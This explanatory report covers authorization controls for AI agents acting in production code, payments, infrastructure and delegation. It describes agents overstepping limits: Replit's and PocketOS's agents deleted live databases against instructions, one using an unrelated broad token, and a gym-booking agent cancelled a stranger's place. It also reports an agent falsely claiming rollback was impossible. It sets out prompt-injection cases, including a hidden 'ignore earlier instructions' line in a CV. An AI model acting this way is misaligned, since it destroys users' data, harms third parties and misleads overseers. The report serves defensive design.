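# Authorization for high-risk AI agent actions: production code, payments and trading, critical infrastructure, and delegation between agents

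## What it means to authorize an AI agent's action

Authorization is the decision that a particular person or program may carry out a particular action under stated conditions. For example, a bank's software checks whether a teller may reverse a payment, and a company's file server checks whether an employee may open a folder. Usually a person requests a specific action and the program carries it out. An AI agent, by contrast, is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by calling tools, so the person who wants the result may never see the individual steps. Agents can now run commands on live software, spend money, adjust industrial equipment and hand tasks to other agents, and a mistake in any of these can do far more harm than a wrong answer in a chat window.

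*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, distinguishes agents, which act on outside services, from chatbots, which produce text. The decisions behind an agent's actions come from the model while it is running, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand.

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a shell command, a database query or a payment. The agent software shows the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, the software executes the request, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside programs and data. The MCP specification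 (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but doesn't prescribe how to ask. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all from the sixteen months to February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

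Authority is everything a person or agent is able and allowed to access or change. When a manager asks an agent to prepare a report, the agent should not acquire all of the manager's authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes authorization as delegating part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organization's rules. An approval is an explicit yes from the user or a designated reviewer to a sensitive action or a wider authorization. Giving an agent an email tool enables it to send mail but does not determine whether it may send a particular message to a particular recipient.

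Systems usually authorize an agent's actions through credentials. A credential is a secret or signed token that a system accepts as proof of who is calling and what the caller may do. The limits written into it, called its scope, specify which operations the caller may perform, on which resources, and for how long. Some credentials have few limits. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns about the long-lived keys that developers often give to agents. Such a key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it, and it tends to give access to the whole service.

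Authentication establishes who is calling a service, and people often confuse it with authorization. According to South, the service must determine whether this agent may perform this action on behalf of this person at this time. Authentication only identifies who is involved, which for an agent's request means both the software and the person behind it. If an agent logs in with its user's own password, the service can't distinguish the two, and the logs can't show which one deleted a file.

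### One request, from goal to effect

Suppose a developer tells an agent to clean up the test environment, a copy of the company's systems that programmers use to try things out. The agent software passes this request to the model, along with a list of tools and a standing instruction from the company never to touch production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. The model responds with a tool call to list the company's databases, which returns forty names. The model has to work out which ones belong to the test environment, and it picks several, including one named "orders-copy". It then writes a tool call to delete orders-copy. The software attaches a credential and sends the call to the cloud provider that hosts the database, which finds the credential valid and deletes the database. The developer never mentioned orders-copy, and if a live sales page read from it, that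 page is now broken.

A check can sit at four points on this path: in the instructions to the model, in the software that runs the agent, in the credential, and in the system that receives the request.

Instructions are the weakest of these because the model has to interpret them. Told "Never touch production," it may fail to apply the instruction to a production database whose name doesn't identify it as one, or it may follow a contrary instruction from another source. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, contrasts a freeze on changes "expressed as words the model could ignore" with a policy check in code that rejects the request. Surapani and colleagues likewise deny that a prompt can count as an enforcement point. They accept that training models to rank their operators' instructions above other text reduces improper requests, and they would keep such training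 as a first filter. But it doesn't guarantee compliance, and it leaves no record that a rule was applied.

The software that runs the agent can block a tool call before it executes. If the check is deterministic, meaning a fixed rule in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same request, the model cannot get past it by persuasion or by misreading the rule. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a deterministic gate that treats every call from the model as an untrusted request and forwards it only when the conditions for authorization hold. Many checks at this point are not deterministic. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 enforce their rules with ordinary code or by asking the user. Some of the others use a second AI model as a reviewer, which attackers can also fool. Even a deterministic check covers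 only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that may write and run its own scripts can bypass it with a script that contacts the cloud provider directly.

The credential's limits apply even when the model misunderstands something. If the credential in the example had covered only the test environment, the model could have misjudged all forty names without harming production. But scopes are coarse. A typical one permits sending email without specifying the task, recipient or text the user had in mind. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records the content and recipient correctly, but the system that issues the credential reduces them to a general permission to send mail. The mail service will accept that credential as genuine and deliver any message to anyone. NIST also warns that agents pursuing a goal may find forgotten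 credentials and gain wider access through them.

The receiving system has final control over an action because the effect happens there. The cloud provider could refuse to delete any database with live connections, regardless of the credential it receives or what the model writes. But the provider usually gets only a valid credential and a command, with no information about what the developer asked for. Surapani and colleagues, who divide the possible positions for a check more finely, into six, find that the closer a check is to the resource, the more control it has over the action and the less information it has about the task. They recommend layering checks at several positions.

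Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, apply to all of these checks. Least privilege means that a program gets only the authority its current task needs, so the clean-up agent would receive a credential for only the test environment. Complete mediation means that the system checks every protected operation, so the provider would check the fortieth deletion in the same way as the first, whether it came from the agent or from the agent's script.

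### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The agent in the example so far has not faced an attack such as prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

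Databases once suffered widely from a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form. Engineers dealt with it by keeping commands and data separate. David C doubts that the same fix is available for language models, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He argues from how the models work and does not estimate how often attacks succeed. The practical conclusion is to assume that some attacks will get through and to use deterministic safeguards to limit what the model can then do.

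David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a problem from the era of shared mainframes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a computing company, that had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory. It would also write debugging output to any file the user named. A user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority over the file that the user lacked, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using. A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its high authority at the prompting of someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a reference that both names a file and carries permission to write to it. Some current schemes for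 agents use the same idea in signed tokens that narrow permissions.

Surapani and colleagues show how the two problems combine. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't tell it that the task was read-only. Authentication works at every step, so the payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

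### Why agents strain older access control

In conventional software, the sequence of calls is in the code, so an engineer can review it in advance and decide what access each step needs. Zhou and Zhang attribute the difficulty with agents to the loss of that sequence. The user states a goal, the agent chooses the operations, and each result may change the plan. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be predictable at deployment.

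Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. For example, an agent might prepare a report from approved records on the company's own machines, or it might pull a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan does need every permission it requests, so a reviewer who sees only that plan won't learn that the job could be done with fewer. Among the plans that do the job well enough, the agent should therefore look for a plan $\pi$ whose required permissions $A(\pi)$ are all in $G$, the set available under the current authorization. It should propose a wider authorization only when it finds none.

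An agent also has to use information from documents without following instructions in them. A company directory may identify Alice as the partner contact the user meant, while a retrieved document may contain an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant, but the directory only clarifies whom the user already authorized the agent to contact. Adding Bob would expand that authorization, so someone with the authority to expand it must approve the change.

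Authorization can also fail over time or when several agents work at once. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent with permission to buy one item. It splits the job between two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A retry after a timeout can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first one went through. Checking each credential separately catches neither problem. The agents need a shared count, and each must reserve its purchase from that count in a single indivisible step before buying.

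An approval can also remain in force after the facts it rested on have changed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined seventeen security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts had changed, for instance after someone had rewritten an approved script. Santos-Grueiro then gave five models tasks whose prompts stated the authorization rule, and changed the facts during the tasks. When they were not notified of a change, all five mostly went ahead with unauthorized effects, even where they could have looked it up. Timely notices prevented nearly all such effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

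Checking for approval at the moment of writing worked better than notices. In one coding test, agents on GPT, Fable and Sonnet attempted twelve writes to production after the owner had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only the state of the resource applied all twelve, while one that also checked for a live approval applied none. Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to meet every condition, because otherwise different approvals could each meet some of them. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a ticket, the ticket moves to version 8, and the owner approves the change again but then withdraws this second approval. A service that checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current version would find both and allow the change, even though no live approval covers version 8. The guarantee covers only facts listed in the policy and effects that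 pass through the check, so someone still has to work out beforehand what an approval depends on. In the simpler version taught in the UT Austin slides, an approval covers one exact action, works once, expires after fifteen minutes, and lapses if anything the reviewer saw has changed.

Making an action wait for a person's decision, an arrangement called a human in the loop, is not enough by itself. NIST points to consent fatigue, in which people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" without reading. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer over which the user had little control. These problems explain the interest in sorting actions by risk, so that people see fewer requests and have reason to read them.

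Most of the hard cases come from four domains. In production code, one command from an agent with a broad credential can erase live data or take a service down. In payments and trading, money goes to other parties who may not return it, and software can repeat a bad order faster than anyone can intervene. In critical infrastructure, agents may reach operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing, so a wrong command has physical consequences. In delegation between agents, each call may look harmless by itself even as the authority behind it widens or loses its conditions in passing from a person to an agent and then to other agents.

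## How six cyber security agencies sort agent actions by risk

In May 2026 six government agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, non-binding advice on using AI agents safely, part of which covers which actions should wait for a person. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

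The agencies recommend that organizations classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match. They don't define the three terms. Impact most naturally means how much harm a wrong action would do, and reversibility means how far someone could undo it. Likelihood is presumably the chance that the action goes wrong, which depends a good deal on what the agent has read. An agent that has just opened emails from strangers is more likely to be following an injected instruction than one that has read only the company's own files.

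The agencies want a human checkpoint for actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (sending data out of the organization's network) and the deletion of critical records. They also say the system should hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. Deleting a log can look like routine cleanup because it rarely stops anything from working, but investigators need the log to find out what an agent did. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions let it delete the logs even when the person asking is outside the privileged IT group.

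The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. One reason is that agents sometimes achieve a goal in a way nobody wanted. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that has to maximize a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. If that agent also classified its own actions, it might well rate the change as routine maintenance.

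### Stricter checks for higher stakes

The agencies recommend that several agents approve an action before it goes ahead if the risk is moderate, and that a person approve it too if the risk is high. For example, if an agent proposes a new delivery address for a supplier, a second agent compares the address with the supplier's file, and the change goes ahead if both approve. Deleting the file would require a person's approval as well as the agents'.

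Agreement between agents provides less assurance when they share a weakness. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same forged letter may both accept it as genuine. The agencies set no standard for how independent the agents must be. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, treats a check independent of the acting model as a condition for automating an action. It ranks fixed rules and formal methods above checks by another model.

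In addition to approval, the agencies recommend measures to verify that the right program is carrying out an action. For high-impact actions, they recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues when the agent needs them and which expire soon afterwards, so an attacker who finds one later can't use it. The agent should also supply a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call. Typically, the service sends a new random value and the agent signs it with a secret key, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded proof. A central policy service should then decide on each request anew. To illustrate the risk of not doing so, the agencies describe a customer-support system that checks permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decision while the attacker reaches account-management functions.

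None of this replaces the approval, since an agent that someone has misled will sign a harmful request with a genuine key.

### Why a model should not set the risk level

A person or program has to assign each request to a risk category while the agent is running. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers this step in more detail than the agencies do. It sets a baseline of three tiers. Read-only operations proceed without review, and low-risk writes need one reviewer. Payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. The classifier uses the kind of operation, the resource it affects and signals about the particular request, such as its frequency, time of day, origin and any recent anomalies.

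AWS argues against relying on a language model to sort actions by risk if that model reads the same untrusted content as the agent making the request. For example, an email might ask for a payment and add that the company treats such transfers as routine and low-risk. The email may lead the agent to request the payment, and it may also lead a second model that reads it to rate the risk as low. A rule in ordinary code that sends every payment to a reviewer is unaffected by the email's wording. AWS therefore uses deterministic rules to make the final decision and allows a model's assessment only as an optional input that the rules check again. A company could, for instance, let the model raise the risk level but never lower it.

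The same argument counts against one of the agencies' suggestions, which is to have a secondary agent check that new tasks comply with policy before they start. This extra check can be useful, but if that agent reads the malicious text, its approval can't be the deciding one.

Fixed rules also have a weakness, because someone must write a correct rule for each kind of request. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) wrote such rules for 536 tools in *Can You Undo It?*. They point out that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can also call functions that change it. Their classifier puts any call it doesn't recognize in the least reversible class. Using the labels that tool developers supply would be easier, but for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, those labels led to a different class from the one in their draft list.

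AWS and the agencies also differ on actions in the middle of the risk scale. AWS asks for a human reviewer even for low-risk writes, while the agencies would let several agents approve an action of moderate stakes. The AWS approach protects better against a deception that fools several agents at once, but it produces many more requests, and AWS warns that tired reviewers approve without thinking. It therefore permits standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that match it proceed without another review. Each standing approval must apply to a specific command, form of input or resource, and the riskiest operations should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. If no reviewer answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

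### Six actions scored

The ratings below are for an imaginary water company that uses agents in its office and its plant. They are this report's judgments, because neither the agencies nor AWS rates individual actions in this much detail.

| Action | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Reversibility | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Low, unless it holds passwords or personal data | Low | Nothing to undo unless the contents leak | No approval; a credential that can only read this log |
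| Restart a test server | Low | Moderate, since the agent may pick the wrong server | High | Standing approval for this command on named servers |
| Drop a live table (delete it with all its records) | High | Moderate | Depends on the backup | A second agent and a person; a fixed rule confirms a recent backup; short-lived credential |
| Pay an invoice | Depends on the amount | High, since outsiders write invoices | Low once the money has left | A fixed rule matches the order and bank account; a person approves, and two for large sums |
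| Open a valve | Possibly severe | Low to moderate | The valve can close again, but the water is gone | A plant engineer approves; fixed pressure and flow limits apply regardless |
| Grant another agent access | As high as the access allows | Moderate | The grant is easy to revoke, its consequences may not be | A person approves; the grant is narrow, recorded and expires |

Whether dropping the live table is reversible depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person acting must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the company's last backup dates from midnight and the agent drops the table at noon, restoring the backup loses the morning's records. Restoring even a perfect backup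 can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, it also erased legitimate changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit.

The invoice's impact depends mostly on the amount, which a tool's name doesn't reveal. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, contrasts a transfer of 500 dollars with one of 500,000. It also distinguishes technical reversibility (whether someone can restore the data) from practical reversibility (whether someone can undo the real-world consequences). A refund may be technically simple but still depend on a fraudster's cooperation. Similarly, an operator can close the valve in seconds but can't return the water to the reservoir.

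The agencies' criteria leave out time, which matters for the valve. If pressure is rising in a pipe, waiting for approval may do more harm than a wrong decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available with the time a competent person needs to review the action. If there isn't enough time for review, a person can't approve each action, and the organization must either automate without that approval or not automate at all. The paper's criteria also include whether an adversary can shape the action's inputs, which is why the invoice scores high on likelihood here.

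When one agent grants another access, any harm comes later, from what the second agent does with it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks agent actions in twelve classes, from those with no side effects to those that widen the agent's own powers. Granting credentials to another agent falls in the last class, which the paper labels "amplifying". The agencies likewise want to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and they do not allow unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

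### Ratings without thresholds

The agencies give no numbers, so their advice doesn't tell a company whether a 4,000 dollar payment is moderate or high stakes, or how to weigh a severe but unlikely harm against a mild and frequent one. Leaving this open may be reasonable, because the same sum can be trivial to one firm and ruinous to another. But one company can then review every payment, another can review none below 50,000 dollars, and both can say they follow the guidance.

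*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring the risks of agents, proposes scores for one criterion, irreversibility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading scores 0.00, a database insert with rollback 0.20, deletion with a way to restore 0.70, a committed payment 0.90 and permanent deletion 1.00. These are defaults that a company should replace where its backups or approval procedures warrant different scores. They help rank actions but don't establish the score at which a person should step in.

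Careful raters may also disagree on the ranking. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft ratings in *Can You Undo It?*, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model, and rated 148 tools on a five-level scale. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. This wasn't an independent test, since Sufi is a coauthor, and the model's suggestions contained some errors. But several disagreements came from real ambiguities, such as whether to assume that an outsider had seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. A company has to answer those questions for its own systems before a rating is of much use.

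### Low-risk tasks and the gym booking

The agencies also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, advice that Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, highlighted when the guidance came out. Yet they open the guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An organization that strictly limited agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would seem to have little need for rules about high-stakes actions.

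The agencies' advice and rules are easier to reconcile if the advice applies to tasks and the rules apply to actions, because a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action. The agencies ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own. But they don't say whether an operator that already runs agents on critical systems should withdraw those agents or keep them under the stricter checks.

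An incident that became public in August 2026 began with a very low-risk task, booking a pilates class. Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, used OpenClaw, a program for giving tasks to an AI agent through a chat app, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, Bird asked the agent in April to book the class, and it got around the gym's limit and booked classes months ahead. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it tried this on the person at the top of the list. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent told Bird he had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, and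 it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

The account comes largely from Bird, who has since deleted his blog post and declined a BBC interview. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had commented when Engadget reported the story. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a statement the next day linking the incident to the warnings in its May guidance. It again advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved.

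Bird could have followed the first part of that advice and still had the same result, since booking an exercise class is a low-risk task. Rating the action might also have missed the danger, because cancelling one's own reservation is usually minor and reversible. Here the agent could cancel a stranger's place but not restore it, so it failed Waghmare and Sufi's condition about authority.

Human approval would have given Bird a chance to refuse, but his consent could not have made the cancellation legitimate, because the place belonged to someone else and only that person or the gym could give it up. A classification of impact therefore has to include harm to people who are neither the user nor the operator, and the receiving system must reject some actions even if the user approves them. The gym's server could have checked whether the person asking to cancel a reservation was the one who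 held it.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

The criteria apply to one action at a time, but some harm appears only when several actions combine. Although the agencies warn that agents may chain tools in unexpected sequences and turn minor errors into major ones, their classification method has no step for rating a sequence. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that the problem arises because people authorize a task and software checks individual operations, while the harm occurs in the outcome. A user can approve dozens of operations without approving their combined effect.

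*SABER* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents in simulated project workspaces, measures this kind of harm. Across models, an average of 21.0 percent of runs (range 5.7 to 37.6 percent) ended in harm caused by a series of individually plausible actions.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example with invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Every check on the single action passes because the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, even though the user has forbidden sending the auditor anything but totals.

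Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps track of where data came from. When an agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor records for the new file the ancestry $L$ of every input:

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup L(z_k)$$

So report.csv carries a record of the raw rows, whatever the agent names the file. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares this history with the user's restriction and labels the action allowed, a violation or unknown. In the tests, it blocked both violations and unknowns. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and for one agent it cut the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with a small drop in legitimate tasks completed. The same record can help human reviewers, although the benefit in a small study was uncertain. The method is deliberately cautious because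 it assumes that anything the agent read may have ended up in the file.

Waghmare and Sufi's software uses a simpler rule, based on only part of the history. Once the agent has read data in a session, the software puts any call that could send data out in the highest risk class, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action. The rule would have stopped that action for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. Their rule added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. However, all of the improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

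Some violations can't be detected from any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that is allowed to share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Two weeks might have the same free slots. In one, the user has an ordinary meeting on Tuesday, and the assistant offers Tuesday afternoon. In the other, the meeting is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are true and permitted, but if the assistant chooses between them because of the interview, its choice reveals something about it.

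Pandey and colleagues state the rule as a condition on pairs of runs. If two runs $t$ and $t'$ have the same ordinary inputs, and the same authorized view $D$ of the private context, then they must disclose the same things:

$$D(t) = D(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{disclosed}(t) = \mathrm{disclosed}(t')$$

A single run can't break this rule, because any run is consistent with itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore miss every violation, however capable the model behind it. When the researchers showed nine language models the actions one by one, the models approved nearly all of them, but they flagged the problem when shown both runs together. To enforce such a rule, an organization has to compare runs or accept blocking some harmless offers.

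## Replit and PocketOS: coding agents that deleted live databases

Real agents have made mistakes similar to that of the imaginary clean-up agent that deleted "orders-copy". In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing it in plain language, deleted a customer's live data. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Nobody had attacked either system. Both agents were doing ordinary tasks and had written instructions that should have stopped them. Both customers eventually got their data back. Most of the evidence comes from the customers and the companies that ran the services.

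### Replit, July 2025

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was using Replit's agent to build an app for the community without a developer. According to SaaStr, the deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of work.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. A software team can enforce a freeze by locking the system that releases new code. Lemkin could only tell the agent about it, and by SaaStr's count he warned it eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that came back empty, then ran destructive commands without asking. Lemkin hadn't realized that the app used a single database for both development and live use, so the commands deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

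When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked at the empty results and violated his instructions (Fortune, 2025). A model produces such an explanation afterwards, largely from the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the commands. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature and mentioned database changes. SaaStr calls the claim about the rollback deceptive but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the error. The false claim could have made the loss permanent, because a customer who believed it would have stopped looking for the data.

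Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduced. He said Replit had started to give each app separate databases for development and production. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in beta within days. Masad also promised a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed both measures but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

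According to Replit's current documentation, a setting called DATABASE_URL points to one database in the workspace where the agent builds and another in the published app. The agent can change the development database but can access production data only through a read-only copy. Changes it makes to the development database's structure, such as removing a column, reach production only when the user publishes. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy and waits for approval.

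This prevents the kind of deletion that destroyed Lemkin's data, but data can still be lost in other ways. A user who approves a publication without reading the warnings can still delete a production column that the agent removed in development. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the change, publishing deletes the data in it. The restriction applies to the database that Replit manages, but some apps use an outside database and store its connection details in the project. An agent that can read those details could presumably write to that database. Separation was also slow to reach older apps. Copying an app used to copy its database address, so the original and the copy shared one database. Replit didn't shut down the last of these shared databases until June 2026.

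### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the second incident on X the day after it happened, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, on a routine task in PocketOS's staging (test) environment when the agent found a credential that did not match. By his account, the agent decided, without being asked to delete anything, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS.

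To delete the volume, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also allowed every other operation on the account, including deletion. The agent used it to send a single command, volumeDelete, to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and nine seconds later PocketOS's production database was gone. The customer's backups were also deleted because Railway kept them on the same volume.

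When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation warrants the same caution as the Replit agent's, though it fits the sequence of events.

Crane's post shows that the deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. He wrote on a Saturday about "yesterday afternoon", and gave 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Some reports give 25 April, including an article in the same database that dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25". That day was a Saturday, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* confirms that Crane published his post then.

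The widely repeated figure of 30 hours also comes from the post. It is the time between the deletion and Crane's writing the post, not the length of the outage. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By the time he posted, PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

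Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". Reports that PocketOS had lost three months of records were accurate over the weekend, but the loss was temporary. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, even for customers who set up no backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. He doesn't explain why Railway took more than a day to find out that it could restore the data.

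### Which checks would have stopped the deletions

| Check | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | In place, and failed | In place, and failed |
| Separate environments | Would have stopped it | In place, but the token worked in both |
| Narrow token | Would have stopped it, given a separate live database | Would have stopped it if limited to domains |
| Delayed delete | Little help if the agent deleted records inside a running database | Would have let Crane undo it |
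| Confirmation the agent can't give itself | Would probably have stopped it | Would have stopped it if the request identified the volume as production |

PocketOS's written rules had a gap. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a project's code history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through a web request is far more destructive, but it isn't a git command. A careful employee would have understood that the rule's purpose covered the deletion too, and the project also had a general rule against guessing. Lemkin's freeze had no such gap, so better wording would not necessarily have saved his data.

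Separate environments would have protected Lemkin, but Crane already had them when the PocketOS database was deleted. The company had separated its data but not its credentials, so an agent working on a staging task could delete a production volume with a token that worked across the whole account. Separation works only if it covers every credential the agent can find, including those in files unrelated to its task.

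Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect had full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest setting. He conceded that Railway's setup process steered people toward that setting. Narrower tokens did exist, but they limited where a token worked, and Crane needed to limit what it could do. If the domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest suitable token would have covered production and could presumably have deleted the production volume. Only a token limited to domain operations would have failed when the agent tried to delete the volume with it. Railway offers detailed permissions through a separate login system meant for outside apps that act on a customer's behalf.

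Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to erase a volume that someone had deleted from the dashboard, so that mistaken deletions could be undone. An earlier post by Abdelwahab shows some of the code for this delay, which calculates a deletion time and marks the volume. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

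With a delay, nobody has to work out whether a person or an agent sent the command, or why. It requires two more days of storage, and it only helps if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. PocketOS's customers noticed by the next morning, but a company might not miss an old archive for months. Delaying the removal of a volume also doesn't protect records deleted inside a database that keeps running, which may be what happened to Lemkin. Replit now keeps a removed production database for seven days, but its documentation treats restoring deleted rows as a separate problem, for which the customer needs a copy from before the deletion.

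The copy also must not be deletable with the credential that deleted the original. Railway's off-site backups met this condition, so the data survived, but only Railway could restore it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for an exact undo, the deletion was irreversible for PocketOS even though its host could reverse it. A backup with a different company, under a credential stored elsewhere, would have let Crane restore the service himself on Friday. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would change its design, and a reply described adding a second backup system as a precaution.

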